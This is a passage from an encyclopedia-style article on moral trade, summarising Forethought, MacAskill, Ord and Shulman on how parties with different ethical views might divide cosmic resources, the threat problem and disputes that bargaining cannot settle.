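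Even someone in a weak bargaining position can gain a lot from trade. If the hedonist controls 90% of resources, a simple division gives her 90.1% of the best possible value and the preference theorist 10.9%, each judged by their own theory. Suppose the best mixed design achieves 80% of the best possible value on each theory. They could agree to use it for just under half of all resources and use the rest for bliss minds. The hedonist would still get 90.1%, and the preference theorist would get about 40%.

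Forethought doubts that designs like these will exist for most pairs of linear theories. If each theory's best use of matter is very specific, a compromise probably won't be much better on either theory than splitting the resources between them. There is only weak evidence that the best uses are far better than the rest, but we can't assume that good mixed designs are common either.

People with similar views may have less to gain from a deal than people with very different views. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie could probably reach a better deal with Claudia than with Bob, because nobody can worship two gods at once. Forethought calls this a "narcissism of small differences". This problem matters little to two hedonists who each think the other's hedonium is 95% as good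 as their own.

### Moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord named and analysed such bargains in *Moral Trade* (2015). Two children who each prefer the other's packed lunch can both gain by swapping. People with different moral views can likewise make trades that each thinks will satisfy her own view better than no trade would. *Moral trade*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, gives the example of Paul, who agrees to become a vegetarian if Greg gives 1% of his income to charities that fight poverty. Each man cares more about the change the other makes than about the one he makes himself.

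Forethought lists several differences between people that would make trade worthwhile even with very advanced technology. They may value different natural resources, such as habitable rocky planets. They may value different places, with some caring more about our solar system than about distant galaxies. They may discount the future at different rates, or have different attitudes to risks that nobody can remove, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

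The next table shows what deals like these could achieve. Suppose a coin toss will decide who controls the universe if two people can't agree, so each expects about half of the possible value without a deal. Assume also that neither sees any value in what the other would build, except when the two are the hedonist and the preference theorist.

| The two parties | The deal | Share of possible value for each |
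|---|---|---|
| Hedonist and preference theorist, with no mixed design | Half of all resources each | 50.5% and 50.5% |
| Hedonist and preference theorist, with the shared design | The shared design everywhere | 95% and 95% |
| An environmentalist who values only habitable planets, found around 1% of stars, and a hedonist who can use any star | Stars with habitable planets for the environmentalist, the rest for the hedonist | 100% and 99% |
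| Someone with a discount rate of 0.01% a year and someone with a rate of zero | The Milky Way for the impatient person, all other galaxies for the patient one | Almost 100% each |
| Someone with a bounded view who gets half the possible value from one galaxy, and someone with a linear view | 1,000 galaxies for the bounded view, the rest for the linear view | 99.9% and almost 100% |

How much people lose under each other's theories is therefore a poor guide to how well they could do by bargaining. The two people with different discount rates could each see the other's ideal universe as almost worthless. Yet both can get nearly everything they want, because the impatient one has almost no use for distant galaxies. The hedonist and the preference theorist can gain little by bargaining without a mixed design, because they want the same matter for different purposes.

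The person with the bounded view accepts her deal because she is averse to risk and would much rather have 1,000 galaxies for certain than a 50% chance of 20 billion. If she already owned half the universe, she would want something in return for giving up galaxies, though not much. Forethought describes a similar deal in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and total utilitarians take every other galaxy.

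A small group can also do well if it cares intensely about something that others hardly value. Forethought compares such a group to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He might acquire most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because the other collectors would rather have his money. Similarly, a minority who cared about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well, if doing so were cheap.

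### What could prevent a good deal

If only a narrow range of futures is nearly as good as the best one, Forethought thinks trade is the most likely way for humanity to reach that range. This requires a minority, which could be as small as one person in a million, to have the right moral view and to want to devote most of their resources to the good. They must also be able to bargain with everyone else.

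Advanced AI might remove some of the obstacles that limit trade today. It could make contracts impossible to break, so people wouldn't have to trust each other, and it could make it very easy to search for deals. But people often trade because they expect different things to happen, and this reason might become less important if everyone has excellent advice about the facts. Some people might also refuse a deal they consider wrong to make, even if they think it would improve the world, as some people do with carbon offsets.

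If a few people control everything, they are less likely to include anyone with the right view, and others will have nothing to offer them in trade. Even if power is widely shared, a majority could ban things that a minority considers extremely valuable. Forethought points out that most rich countries ban the distribution of psychedelic drugs, which a minority values highly and which arguably do little social harm. People might also vote to show loyalty to a group instead of weighing the reasons for each option.

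The timing of the bargain also matters. People might be satisfied with ordinary comforts if they bargain soon, but may demand galaxies once they already have those comforts. People also don't yet know what they would value after long reflection, so they might more readily agree now to a fair process for deciding.

An early agreement could lock in values that people would later reject. MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to a particular vision of the future. He would rather aim for what he calls *viatopia*, a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. This suggests agreeing early about how to share resources and settle disputes, and deciding later what to build.

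The people with the right view might also have too few resources to bargain with. If that view is linear and good mixed designs don't exist, the share of value they achieve will be close to the share of resources they control. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists' share of the people who want ever more resources, for any purpose, might be about ten times their share of the population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, that would be about 1%. Altruists are more common today among people who think on a cosmic scale, but this advantage may shrink as wealth and reflection lead others to want galaxies for their own purposes.

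### Threats

Ordinary trade leaves both sides better off, but the ability to bargain also makes threats possible. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

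Threats can do enormous damage even if people rarely carry them out. Forethought supposes that executed threats use 1% of all resources in the worst possible way. If a unit of bads counts as much as a unit of goods, the value of the future falls from 100% to 98% (99% − 1%). If bads count 100 times as much, the value falls to −1% (99% − 100%), which is worse than extinction.

The people who care most about suffering are the easiest to threaten. If they always give in, nobody will carry out a threat, but they could still lose most of their resources. Forethought adds that people with the right moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves, which would put them at a disadvantage.

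Today's laws prohibit many threats, particularly threats of violence, but they don't prohibit every threat that could destroy value, and it may be hard to say objectively which threats those are. Forethought isn't confident that groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would last. It says it hasn't studied the problem in depth. There is little public research on it, partly because writing about threats might encourage people to make them.

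Forethought thinks that if people carry out threats on a small but meaningful scale, trade is likely to produce a mostly-great future only on a bounded view that subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit and doesn't give bads much more weight than goods. If people can prevent such threats, Forethought expects trade to produce a mostly-great future on every kind of view it considers except linear ones. It recommends working hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice, and giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy.

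Arguments about convergence and trade have changed MacAskill's estimate of how good the future will be. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Some of these arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. This estimate is a personal judgement. It averages over many possible futures, so it is compatible with a small chance of a near-best future and a large chance of one that achieves very little of what is possible.

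### Disputes that trade cannot settle

If one side thinks the other's universe is worse than nothing, dividing the resources may not help. Suppose a total utilitarian and a critical-level utilitarian with a critical level of 2 each control half the universe in the logarithmic model. By her own theory, the critical-level utilitarian gets 100% of the possible value in her half and −739% in the other, an average of about −320%. She would need to control about 88% of all resources for the good in her part to outweigh what she sees as the bad in the rest.

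The two utilitarians could still agree to give every being in the universe a welfare of about 2.09. The total utilitarian would then get 70% of the possible value, the same as she gets from the split, and the critical-level utilitarian would go from −320% to 22%.

But the terms of the deal depend on what would happen without it. If the total utilitarian may build whatever she likes in her half, the critical-level utilitarian has to offer concessions to stop her from creating lives with a welfare of 1. If nobody may create beings without everyone's consent, the total utilitarian has to make the concessions. The total utilitarian thinks that creating these lives benefits those who live them, but for the critical-level utilitarian it does as much damage as a carried-out threat, even though the total utilitarian has no wish to harm anyone. Bargaining can't settle which of them is right, or what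 each is entitled to do before the bargaining starts.

Some people could gain very little from any deal. A deal can offer a strict negative utilitarian, for example, only less suffering or a lower risk of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some environmentalists might want nearly all of the reachable universe kept as a permanent nature reserve. These environmentalists would see giving half of it to settlers as a heavy loss, while people who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock would see the reserve as a waste.

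People who might never exist, and digital minds that own nothing, can't take part in the bargain. Their interests count in it only if someone with resources cares about them.

Many societies already have customs that settle what people may do before they start to bargain. Carl Shulman points out that human moral practice includes more than a ranking of outcomes. It also includes norms that let people with different ideologies live together in a liberal society, and norms that let families that put themselves first treat each other fairly. Most forms of utilitarianism leave these norms out. He thinks that if their supporters had unlimited power, the results would be ruinous for almost everyone alive. For example, a hedonist might take the means of life from every living thing to produce more hedonium, and someone focused on reducing suffering might want to remove every being that could suffer.

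Shulman concludes that most people have reason to stop supporters of any form of utilitarianism from gaining absolute power. Many utilitarians also have reason to support something less frightening, because they may achieve more of what they value if they don't endanger what others value. He objects to hedonism in particular because it gives no intrinsic weight to a person's wish to keep her memories, knowledge or autonomy, so someone who forced pleasure drugs on her could claim to be acting for her own good.

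These norms, like a rule against killing, would protect people on Earth but offer much less guidance about uninhabited galaxies, which contain nearly all the resources in dispute.
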